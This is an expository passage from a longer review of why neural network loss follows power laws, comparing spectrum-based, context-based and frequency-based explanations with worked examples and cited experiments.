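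## The spectrum view: scaling adds weaker patterns of variation

On the spectrum view, a network learns the strongest patterns of variation in the data first, and scaling lets it learn weaker ones. The strengths of these patterns make up the covariance spectrum, which can be computed directly from the data. The earlier accounts need a list of separate items, which nobody has for real text or images.

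### A two-pixel example

A simple example is a large collection of pictures with only two pixels each. The brightness of each pixel has a variance of 5. The covariance of the two pixels is the average product of each pixel's deviation from its mean. Here it is 4, so the pixels tend to be bright or dark together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

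The sum and difference of the two pixels, each divided by √2 to keep the total variance the same, describe the pictures equally well. These two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 - 4 = 1. They correspond to two patterns, one where the pixels brighten together and one where they change in opposite directions. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and their variances are its eigenvalues, which make up the covariance spectrum.

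The second pattern has only a ninth of the variance of the first, though nearly every picture contains some of it.

### Learning one direction at a time

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the right answer is also a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. We can then derive the loss as a function of training time in four steps.

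1. Describe the inputs by their eigenvectors, and let e_i be the gap between the model's weight along direction i and the correct weight. Because the directions are uncorrelated, the average squared error is Σ λ_i e_i², where λ_i is the i-th eigenvalue.
2. Each step of gradient descent reduces e_i by an amount proportional to λ_i e_i. The gap therefore shrinks as exp(-λ_i t), where t is the training time in suitable units. In the two-pixel example, the gap for the weaker pattern takes nine times as long to halve.
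3. If the correct weights are all equal, the loss at time t is proportional to Σ λ_i exp(-2λ_i t). Directions with λ_i well above 1/t now add almost nothing to the loss, while those with λ_i well below 1/t add nearly as much as they did at the start.
4. If λ_i ∝ i^-(1+α), as it roughly is for the pixels of photographs, the boundary between the two groups is at rank n ∝ t^(1/(1+α)). The directions beyond it have a total variance proportional to n^-α.

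The loss therefore falls as t^(-α/(1+α)). The frequency view uses the same algebra, with probability in place of variance and the number of examples in place of training time. In Hutter's model, the error after D examples is Σ p_k (1-p_k)^D, which is close to Σ p_k exp(-p_k D) when D is large.

The exponent of the loss depends on the correct weights as well as the spectrum. With α = 0.5 and equal correct weights, the loss falls as t^-0.33. If the squares of the correct weights instead fall as i^-0.5, so that weaker directions also matter less to the answer, the loss falls as t^-0.67. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) uses separate exponents for the spectrum and the target.

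### Word frequencies as eigenvalues

For single words, the connection between the two views is more than an analogy. The simplest way to give a word to a linear model is as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. How fast a linear model without a constant term learns depends on the second-moment matrix of its inputs, which is the covariance matrix computed without subtracting the means. Each entry is the average product of the values at two positions in the list.

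Two different positions never both hold a 1, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of the time that a word's position holds a 1, which is the word's frequency. The eigenvalues are therefore the word frequencies, and a rare word corresponds to a weak direction. For example, a language with three words of frequencies 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would have those same numbers as its eigenvalues.

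Kunstner and Bach (2025) used this identity in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* to study how long a model takes to learn to predict each word from the one before it. They assumed that word frequencies follow a power law and that, after each word, the sorted frequencies of possible next words follow the same law. For α above zero, they got the exponent derived above, and the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy did not depend on vocabulary size.

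Zipf's original law (α = 0) gives a different curve. With a vocabulary of d words, removing a fraction τ of the reducible error takes about ½·d^τ steps. For 32,000 words, each tenfold increase in steps removes about 22% of the original reducible error. Removing half of it takes about 90 steps, and removing 90% takes about 5,700.

Kunstner and Bach compared this prediction with a model trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The match was close but not exact. It is weaker evidence about language than it seems because, as they point out, their assumption about next words would also hold for a text of independently chosen words. In such a text, the current word would not help predict the next, but the model would still improve slowly because it would have to learn the same predictions separately for each current word.

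They also studied sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, however small the gradient, so rare words slow it down less. For Zipf-distributed words, the number of steps sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, whereas the number gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size.

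With a step size tuned to the length of the run, the error left by sign descent eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps for every α ≥ 0, and α affects only the constant factor. Changing the optimiser has therefore removed the data's exponent from the law for training time, which is a serious problem for any attempt to predict that law's exponent from the data.

Enoch and Dohmatob used the same eigenvalues to study limited width. Their model compresses each word into N random numbers before predicting the next one. On average, it recovers a share p_i/(p_i + ν) of what there is to learn about the words that follow word i, where p_i is that word's frequency and ν is the value that makes the shares add up to N. The model recovers half for a word with frequency ν, 91% for a word ten times as common and 9% for one a tenth as common. The share therefore declines gradually as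 words get rarer, and the point where it reaches half moves to rarer words as N grows.

For the slightly negative α of English text, their theorem predicts that in the limit of a very large vocabulary, the error will not fall unless N grows in proportion to the vocabulary size. Real vocabularies are small enough that the error falls well before N reaches that scale.

### Kernels

A linear model can learn much more from features computed from the input, such as products of pixels, than from the input itself. Kernel methods use a very long, often infinite, list of fixed features. They compute only the kernel, a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs, so the features never have to be listed. The derivation above still applies, with the spectrum of the features in place of the spectrum of the pixels.

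When a neural network is extremely wide, each weight barely moves during training, so the output is very nearly a linear function of the weights. The network therefore behaves like a kernel method whose features are fixed before training begins.

Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart, and separately Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan, studied how the error of kernel methods falls with more data. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Bordelon's group showed that a power law in the kernel's spectrum produces a power law in the loss. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended this result to the number of parameters. If the eigenvalues fall as i^-(1+α), the loss falls as D^-α with the amount of data D and as N^-α with the number of parameters N. They checked this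 on features from random networks applied to pictures of handwritten digits, and the measured exponents agreed well with the spectra.

The exponent for data is α here, but it was α/(1+α) in the frequency view. The exponents differ because each training example in a kernel method contains a little of every pattern, so D examples are enough to estimate roughly the D strongest ones. In the frequency view, a one-hot word provides information only about that word, so the learner can't learn a rare word until it appears in the data.

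| Resource | Exponent for rare items | Exponent for weak patterns | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | α | 32% for both |
| Gradient descent steps | α/(1+α) | α/(1+α) | 46% for both |
| Training examples | α/(1+α) | α | 46% for rare items, 32% for weak patterns |

Two datasets can therefore have identical spectra but different scaling laws for data. This is the clearest difference between the simplest forms of the two views, and experiments could in principle detect it.

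Bahri and colleagues also suggested why the kernel's spectrum might follow a power law. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d and the kernel is smooth, the eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^-(1+s/d), where i is the eigenvalue's rank and s measures the smoothness. For a typical kernel they fall no faster than this, which gives α = s/d. This links the spectrum to Kaplan's idea about the dimension of the data. When Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network with d inputs, the exponents were close to 4/d, but the relationship was much less clear for real images.

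Some power laws provide no information about the data. If a network is much too small for its training set, its loss approaches a plateau, and the distance to that plateau shrinks as 1/D for almost any smooth problem. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* calls all power laws with an exponent of -1 "trivial scaling".

### Where the power law ends

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the images' covariance matrix has only 3,072 eigenvalues. A linear model trained directly on the pixels would run out of directions to learn after 3,072. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) asked in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* how a network could keep improving beyond that point.

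They multiplied the pixels by random weights to produce more than 3,072 outputs. This alone added only zero eigenvalues, because the additional outputs were combinations of the others. They then also replaced every negative output with zero, as many networks do. This nonlinearity extended the power law well past rank 3,072, roughly to the number of outputs or the number of pictures, whichever was smaller.

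To calculate the loss, they built a model in which the data have M hidden features with a power-law spectrum, and the right answer depends on all of them. The learner sees N random mixtures of these features and D examples. When M is much larger than both N and D, and the learner uses the best amount of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the loss is close to

L = L₀·(1/N + 1/D)^α

where L₀ is a constant. Suppose that α = 0.5 and that N and D start out equal. Ten times as much of both leaves 32% of the loss. Ten times the data alone leaves 74%, and even unlimited data leaves 71%, because the number of features has become the bottleneck.

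The power law ends once N and D both exceed M. The learner has then found every hidden feature, and the loss drops to zero, or falls as 1/D if the training answers contain random errors. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this in published results for language models, and suggested trying to measure M for language.

A longer spectrum is not enough to keep the loss falling. In one test, they reduced their artificial data to 784 inputs and then applied random nonlinear features. The spectrum extended past rank 784, but the loss stopped improving at about 784 examples. With real pictures of the digits 7 and 9, which also have 784 pixels each, the loss kept falling well beyond that. The new directions carried further information about the answer in the real pictures but not in the artificial data. This is good evidence that the spectrum view needs an assumption about the target as well as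 about the data.

### Does the exponent survive?

If each layer of a network changed the exponent, the spectrum of the raw data would be a poor guide to scaling. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* proves that in one important case the exponent survives. The data must be Gaussian with α above zero, the weights must be random, and the nonlinearity must be a polynomial, of degree p. For almost all ranks, the eigenvalues of the resulting features then fall as

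(log^(p-1)(i+1) / i)^(1+α)

so the only change is a logarithmic factor. The proof also accounts for the extension that Maloney and colleagues observed. A polynomial of degree p multiplies up to p inputs together, and v inputs have roughly v^p such products, so there are many more directions for the power law to continue into.

Logarithmic factors don't change the exponent in the limit, but they do change the fitted exponent at realistic sizes. For Gaussian data with an exponent of -1.31 and polynomials of degree 2 or 3, a straight-line fit over ranks 11 to 200 gave exponents between -1.06 and -1.17, which lowers the apparent α from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. If α is also the exponent of the loss, one random layer could reduce the apparent scaling exponent by about 45% to 80%.

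Another experiment from the same work passed CIFAR-10 photographs and Gaussian noise with the same covariance through the same random layer. When the layer replaced negative values with zero, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent. The extended spectrum therefore barely reflects what distinguishes photographs from cloud-like noise, which lends some support to the criticism that second-order statistics can't explain what networks can do.

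### Do scaling laws belong to the data?

A stronger version of the spectrum view is that scaling laws are a property of the data rather than of the networks. Any sufficiently flexible network would then show a power law if it trained on a broad enough sample of text or images. The network's design would affect how fast it learns weaker patterns, but the spectrum would determine the shape of the scaling curve.

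Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, which changed the task but not the pictures, and the data exponent stayed about the same. When they added random noise to the pictures in CIFAR-10, the exponent changed considerably. Both results fit the idea that the distribution of the inputs sets the exponent, but the second is weaker evidence because noise also hides the details that a network needs to recognise an object.

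The claim also leaves open why the data should have such a spectrum. One possible answer is hierarchy. Vehicles divide into cars, lorries and buses, cars divide into models, and models divide into versions. Suppose that each level has b times as many distinctions as the one above, and that together they account for r times as much variance. After m levels there are about b^m distinctions, each with a variance proportional to (r/b)^m. Variance is then a power law in rank, with

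α = ln(1/r)/ln b

If b = 10 and r = 0.5, α is 0.30. If r = 1, every level matters equally and α is 0, as in Zipf's law. When r is much smaller than 1, a learner soon learns nearly everything that matters. When r is above 1, most of the variation is in details too fine for any learner to pick up. Steady improvement over many orders of magnitude therefore requires r to be slightly below 1.

This explanation is plausible, since much of the world is organised into kinds and subkinds. But it assumes that b and r are the same at every level, which is nearly the same as assuming a power law, and it doesn't predict either number. It also requires the finer distinctions to help with prediction, which the extra directions in Maloney's artificial data did not.

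The data alone can't determine the exponent for training time, because sign descent and gradient descent have different exponents on identical data. A more defensible claim is that the data make a power law possible, and the network and its training help determine the exponent.

### Networks that learn their features

All the models in this section have fixed features, but a deep network changes its features as it trains, and most of its usefulness seems to come from doing so. If the network can strengthen a weak pattern that matters to the task, the spectrum it started with no longer determines the order or speed of learning.

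Maloney and colleagues took the success of their model as a sign that feature learning probably isn't essential to scaling laws, since fixed features already produce both the power law and the plateaus. It is reasonable to infer that scaling laws can exist without feature learning, but it doesn't follow that real networks have the same exponents as fixed-feature models. Bahri and colleagues, for instance, found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

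*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studied a solvable model that does learn its features. Feature learning nearly doubled the exponent for training time on hard tasks but left the exponents unchanged on easy ones. A task is hard if the network's initial features can represent the answer only with weights whose squares add up to infinity. The task in the derivation at the start of this section is hard when there are infinitely many directions, because the derivation gives them all equal weight. Experiments with small networks on artificial functions and images supported the distinction between easy and hard tasks.

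The objection is therefore strong against predicting exponents from the raw data's spectrum, but weaker against the idea that a power law in the data leads to one in the loss. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, the loss still follows a power law after the features change, though a steeper one.

Measurements inside trained networks support the same conclusion. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, the spectrum of CIFAR-10 pixels had a fitted exponent of -1.35. After training, the spectrum of the last hidden layer was still close to a power law in all three networks tested, with exponents of -1.40, -1.46 and -1.53. These exponents correspond to an α of 0.35 for the pixels and 0.40 to 0.53 for the trained layers, so a prediction based on the pixels would use a different exponent from one based on the learned features.

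## The context view: more data lets a model use more distant words

On the context view, the data determine the scaling law through how much text a model needs to learn how distant words help predict the next one, rather than through word frequencies. The physicists Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart have developed much of this view, and one of their experiments tests it directly against Zipf's law.

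### A grammar with common and rare rules

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) trained networks on artificial texts generated by a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several others. Each text starts as a single symbol, which could stand for its topic. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those with two more, and this repeats until the last row, whose symbols are the tokens. The network sees only the tokens and has to infer the upper levels of the tree that produced them.

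One of these grammars has 32 symbols at each level, and each symbol can be replaced by any of eight pairs of symbols. No two symbols share a pair, so only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs occur. Because the other pairs are missing, each token gives some information about the others.

In the simplest grammar, a symbol's replacements are all equally likely. Cagnetta and colleagues instead made the probabilities of the rules at one level follow a power law with tail exponent α, then trained networks on two tasks.

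For classification, the network sees every token and has to name the symbol at the top of the tree. Its error fell as D^(-α/(1+α)), where D is the number of examples. This is the exponent in Hutter's model, and *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data* (Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) had already reported it for this task. A network learns a rule once it has enough examples to detect that the tokens the rule produces are correlated with the label, and a rule half as common takes twice as many examples. The network correctly labels texts it has never seen, so it is doing more than memorising. The tree affects only a constant factor and the point where the power law begins. In a tree with two levels, the power law begins at about 625 examples with 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, and at about 10,000 examples with 100 of each.

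In next-token prediction, where the network predicts the last token from the others, the exponent did not depend on α. In the long run, the transformers' loss fell with the same slope across rule probabilities ranging from equal to the extreme case where a symbol always has the same replacement. The rule frequencies changed only the floor and the local details of the curve.

### Why the two tasks differ

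The top symbol depends on every part of the text, so a network can't classify well until it can trace the tokens all the way up the tree. After that, its remaining errors come from rare rules. A network that predicts the last token can improve one level at a time, because that token depends most on the token next to it, less on the pair before that, and still less on the four before those. Each new level lets the network use more distant tokens.

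Cagnetta and Wyart had worked out these steps for equally likely rules in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024). With 32 symbols and eight rules per symbol, their formulas give the following.

| Levels learned | Preceding tokens used | Examples needed | Estimated loss above the floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 0.32 |
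| 4 | 15 | 89 million | 0.09 |

Going one level deeper takes 8², or 64, times as many examples, because the path through the tree between the two tokens becomes two rules longer. After the first few levels, each further level cuts the loss above the floor to about a quarter of its previous value, because the grammar allows only a quarter of all pairs. If the loss above the floor falls to a quarter with every 64-fold increase in data, the exponent is 1/3.

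Rare rules blur these steps but don't change the spacing between them. With α = 0.5, the rarest of eight rules takes about 23 times as many examples to learn as the most common. This ratio is the same at every deeper level, so learning a given rule's effect one level further up still takes 64 times as much data. In a tree with only one level, there is nothing more distant to learn, so the rule frequencies do affect the scaling, and the loss approaches its floor as D^(-α/(1+α)).

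This is good evidence that Zipf-distributed rules need not control the scaling of next-token prediction, even when the data contain them. But the test favours the tree as the explanation, because each symbol has only eight rules, a very short tail compared with tens of thousands of words, and only one level has rare rules. Cagnetta and colleagues believe the result would hold with power laws at every level, but they did not show this. Their trees also all have the same shape, unlike those of real sentences.

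### How correlations fade

If each word depended only on the word before it, information about a word would fade by a constant factor at every step, so correlations would decay exponentially with distance. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) cites a theorem that such a process cannot produce power-law decay.

Henry Lin and Max Tegmark explained in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) why a tree can make the correlation between tokens decay as a power law. The path between two tokens runs up to their nearest shared ancestor and down again. If every symbol splits in two, the path between tokens n apart has only about 2·log₂ n links. Suppose 70% of the correlation survives each link. Tokens 1,000 apart are about 20 links apart, so 0.08% of the correlation survives. In a chain of 1,000 links, practically none would.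 Correlation decays exponentially with the length of the path, and that length grows as the logarithm of distance, so correlation decays as a power law in distance.

In physics, power-law correlations often appear only at a critical point, such as the exact temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) sampled texts from tree grammars while varying how random each choice of token was. The correlations stayed close to a power law at every setting they tried. If language has a tree-like structure, it can therefore have power-law correlations without special tuning.

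Whether real text follows a single power law is less certain. *Do neural nets learn statistical laws behind natural language?* reports exponential decay over the first ten characters, followed by a slow decline that people could mistake for a power law. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found a similar pattern in C4, a very large collection of web pages. The information that one character gives about another dropped steeply over the first five to ten characters. The small remainder then fell with distance d as about d^-0.12, over at least a hundredfold range. In Wikipedia the remainder was smaller and seemed to fall more abruptly after about 1,000 characters.

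### How much data a distant word takes

Suppose that the word "ship" makes "captain" slightly more likely a hundred words later. In a small collection of text, chance alone will make many unrelated pairs of words look just as closely linked. These chance correlations shrink as D^-1/2, so detecting a link half as strong takes four times as much text. If real correlations between tokens n apart fall as n^-β, they stand out from the noise only up to a distance

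n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that a language model can't use anything beyond this distance. To test this, they trained small transformers on Shakespeare's plays, one character at a time, and limited how many preceding characters each network could see. The correlations gave a β of about 1.4, so doubling the distance should take about seven times as much data. The amount of data at which each network stopped improving grew with its context length, roughly as the correlations predicted. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result. Both datasets had only a little over a million characters, but the experiment links a count of character pairs to the behaviour of trained networks, which few theories of scaling have done. *Context Scaling* (2026) mentions a separate argument, based on the entropy of the data, that the amount of training data limits the best context length.

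### From context to an exponent

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and Wyart, with Allan Raventós and Surya Ganguli, then used this idea to predict the data exponent. The derivation has four steps.

1. Correlations between tokens n apart fall as n^-β.
2. With D tokens of training data, a model can detect these correlations up to a distance n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
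3. The conditional entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to n^-γ. This is Hilberg's hypothesis, stated per token.
4. A model that makes full use of the last n* tokens, and no use of earlier ones, has a loss above the floor proportional to n*^-γ.

Combining steps 2 and 4 gives

α_D = γ/(2β)

(These letters have nothing to do with Heaps' exponent β or with the γ of Zou and colleagues.)

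Step 4 assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If the error from using them badly shrinks more slowly than D^(-γ/(2β)), that slower rate sets the exponent instead. The team expects this to happen in shallow networks and kernel methods, which handle long contexts poorly because the number of possible contexts grows so fast with length.

The team measured both exponents on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For β, they calculated how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at a given distance than chance would predict, and took the strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table. For γ, they used the losses of trained models, because most long contexts occur only once and counting them wouldn't work.

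| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α_D, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α_D, widest range (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data lengthens the usable context by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or 3.7. The loss above the floor then falls to 3.7^-0.325, or 65%, of its previous value. Halving the loss above the floor would take a context about 8.4 times as long, and therefore about 43 times as much data. On WikiText, ten times as much data lengthens the context by a factor of 3.4 and reduces the loss above the floor to 72% of its previous value.

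### Tests on trained networks

To test the prediction, the team trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each dataset, and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. The networks were large enough that only the data limited their performance.

The last rows of the table show that the slopes of the learning curves agree well with the predictions. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets. The team expects the prediction to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context the network can handle.

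A more detailed test separates the loss by how many tokens precede the predicted one. According to the theory, the learning curve for predictions from 16 tokens should have the same shape as the curve for four, but each stage should require about 11.5 times as much data and occur at a 36% lower loss. When the team rescaled the curves by these factors, they lined up almost exactly on both datasets. The match became visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The alignment is stronger evidence than the slopes alone because few theories would predict how a whole family of curves lines up, while many could produce one exponent of about the right size.

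However, the team judged the match by eye, and the LLaMA-style networks were an exception, with curves that lined up best for β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, but the overall loss of these networks was compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore support different values of β for the same networks, and the team did not explain why.

They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For GPT-2-style networks trained on TinyStories, the loss on predictions from up to 12 tokens of context approached its floor faster than D^-0.185, as the theory requires.

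### Limits of the evidence

In these experiments the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens and have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If the relation for TinyStories held at larger scales, 10,000 times as much data would extend a usable context of 30 tokens to about 5,600. Nobody has tested the relation anywhere near that scale.

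A single exponent doesn't fit WikiText even at short distances, because its correlations follow a broken power law whose exponent changes at about 32 tokens. The team fitted β to six distances in the first stage and based their main estimate of γ on the first three context lengths.

The formula could fail badly at long range on the web pages in C4. When a correlation is weak, the information that one character gives about another is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so if the information falls as d^-0.12, β is about 0.06. The usable context would then grow as D^8.3, and a small increase in data would add thousands of characters almost at once. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, the use of long contexts instead improved gradually. The comparison is rough, since it mixes characters with tokens and training time with dataset size. Still, it suggests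 that having enough data to detect a distant correlation does not guarantee that a model can use it.

The team's measurement of γ is also a little circular, because it comes from the same kind of models whose learning the theory predicts. The team responds that several designs, including one that counts token sequences, gave consistent results. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that different families of large language models converge on the same conditional entropy for contexts of up to 32 tokens. Over this range, γ is therefore probably a property of the text, but at longer ranges all the models might share the same weaknesses.

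Das and colleagues also found experimental evidence that both statistics matter. They generated artificial versions of TinyStories with different entropies and ranges of correlation, then trained networks on one version before switching to another. The entropy of the new text had the larger effect on how far the networks' loss stayed above the best possible value. Among texts with similar entropy, those with longer-range correlations were consistently harder to learn.

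The theory describes the loss above the floor, but the team also seems to have fitted both γ and the learning curves to the whole loss, as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020. If the conditional entropy were 1 + 3·n^-0.5 nats, a straight line from n = 1 to n = 16 on logarithmic axes would give an exponent of about 0.30 instead of 0.5. The predicted and fitted values of α_D could still agree, because leaving out the floor lowers both in much the same way. But they would not be comparable with exponents from fits that include a floor, such as the 0.37 of Besiroglu and colleagues.

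This could partly answer an objection from Liu and Gore (2026) in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They accept that exponents between 0.14 and 0.19 fit the early training of language models, but argue that later training follows a steeper law, with an exponent of about 1/3. They suggest that the data's statistics matter early on, when the model spreads its predictions over many tokens, and stop mattering once it concentrates them on fewer.

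The exponent also depends on the kind of network. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, which lets them pick up stronger correlations in the tree grammars. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of convolutional networks fell faster with more data than that of transformers trained on the same texts. So γ/(2β) is not a universal limit on how fast networks can learn from text with those statistics, although nobody has shown that convolutional networks have the same advantage on real language.

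Finally, longer contexts might help mainly because each further word gives a little more evidence about the kind of document, rather than because particular distant words matter. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the slow fall in entropy by uncertainty about each document's own grammar, which a reader resolves gradually. In the simplest model of this sort, each document draws its words independently from its own distribution, so correlations don't weaken with distance. The conditional entropy would still fall as the context grew, but β would be zero and the formula would not apply.

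### Are long-range patterns rare items?

In the tree grammar, which has 32 symbols and eight rules for each, 256 combinations of choices can produce two neighbouring tokens. The number rises to 16,384 for two tokens that meet one level higher in the tree, and to about a million for the level above that. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that the amount of data a network needs to learn each level is proportional to this number. In this grammar, a network therefore learns a level after seeing a typical combination about once, much as Hutter's memoriser learns its items.

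The grammar still doesn't fit the simplest frequency view. Each text contains one combination from every level, so if all the combinations are ranked together, the one at rank k has a frequency of roughly 1/k. This is Zipf's original law, which would not give a power law in the loss if every combination were equally useful. It does here because deeper combinations are also less useful, and each new level the network learns eventually brings only a quarter of the previous level's improvement per text. Rarity determines how much data each level takes, but the exponent also depends on how fast the benefit shrinks from level to level. The basic quantization model assumes that the benefit is constant.

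Real text probably contains other long-range patterns too. A passage's subject slightly changes the probability of nearly every word in it. These links are weak but very common, like the weak directions in the spectrum view. A surname that appeared once, several pages earlier, can make one later token almost certain, which is more like a rare item. Scheibner and colleagues found signs of both patterns. As they gave a model more context, about half of the fall in its average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that it could predict almost perfectly, and the other half came from a small improvement across the rest.

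## The view that power-law data are not needed

The frequency, spectrum and context views all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Zou and colleagues call scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities" of learning from heavy-tailed data with limited resources. If they are right, such data are sufficient for a scaling law, but they might not be necessary. If networks also show power laws when the data have none, finding both Zipf's law in text and a power law in the loss is weak evidence that the first causes the second.

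Why the loss follows a power law, rather than an exponential or some other curve, is a separate question from what sets the exponent. The data could determine the exponent even if they were irrelevant to the form of the curve.

### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues built an artificial language with no power laws. They took 8,192 points, called nodes, and linked pairs of them at random with 53,292 edges, so that each node had about 13 neighbours. A walker starts at one node and keeps stepping to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node counts as a token, and the sequence of nodes visited is the text. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node.

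None of the three earlier views predicts a power law for this random walk. How often the walker visits a node depends on how many neighbours the node has, which varies little, and all steps between connected nodes are equally common. The graph's spectrum doesn't follow a power law either. A longer context doesn't help to predict the next node, which depends only on the current one, and correlations decay exponentially with distance.

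The loss above its floor still fell roughly as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Graphs of other sizes gave very different exponents.

| Graph | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
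| Scale-free, 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In the scale-free graph, the number of neighbours per node follows a power law, so a few nodes have a great many neighbours. Using this graph did not produce a better scaling law, and the fit for parameters was slightly worse. But the comparison is a weak test of the frequency view, because every step is still equally common. The walker visits well-connected nodes more often but then has more neighbours to choose from, and the two effects cancel. The node frequencies fall only as about k^-0.5, which is much flatter than Zipf's law.

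The evidence that these curves are power laws is also limited. Barkeshli and colleagues compared each fit with only one alternative, an exponential with a floor. On the 8,000-node random graph, the exponential's mean squared error was about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data. On the largest graph, it was only 3 and 8 times as large. Fitting better than an exponential doesn't rule out other slowly falling curves. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted values depended on which range of points they used.

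### What counting alone achieves

A learner that simply counts would also show a power law on this task. For each node, it records how often the walker moved on to each neighbour, and uses those shares as its predictions. Chance makes the shares slightly wrong, by an amount that shrinks as D^-1/2, where D is the number of tokens. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of such errors, so the excess loss falls as 1/D. For a graph with v nodes and e edges, it is approximately

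L - E = (2e - v)/(2D)

On the 8,000-node graph this is about 49,000/D, or 0.049 nats after a million tokens and 0.0049 after ten million.

This is the 1/D scaling that appears in almost any smooth problem, which Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited. They contrast it with resolution-limited scaling, where exponents are usually below 1 and depend on the data. This distinction suggests a reply to the random-walk experiment. The walk is defined by about 107,000 probabilities, and a learner can eventually learn them all. On the frequency view, language always has rarer items to learn, so the power law in the random-walk experiment may have a different cause from the one in language.

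The reply is somewhat convincing, but it doesn't explain the exponents. With an exponent of 0.75, ten times as much data leaves 18% of the excess loss, compared with 10% for counting. Counting isn't the best possible method either. A learner that worked out that all neighbours are equally likely would only need to see each one once, and its excess loss would then fall exponentially. The power law on this task therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the data.

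The exponent for parameters is even harder to explain by counting. Barkeshli and colleagues used at least 128 numbers to represent each node, so even their smallest networks had about a million parameters for the 107,000 probabilities, and a simple lack of capacity did not limit them. They suspect that smaller networks often fall short because they are harder to train, not because they can't represent the answer. If so, perfect training at every size might remove the power law for parameters.

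They also suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activations even when the data have none. A version of the spectrum view could then still be right, with the power law in the learned features instead of the raw data.

### Simplified versions of English

In a second set of experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues made simpler versions of real text, a large collection of educational web pages. In the simplest version, each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from counts of adjacent pairs (bigrams). For intermediate versions, they trained transformers with one or two layers on the web pages and sampled text from these models. They then trained fresh two-layer transformers on each version.

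| Training text | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 0.98 | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.04 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Original web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3.18 |

As the text becomes more like real English, the parameter exponent falls by half, while the data exponent stays fairly close to 0.5.

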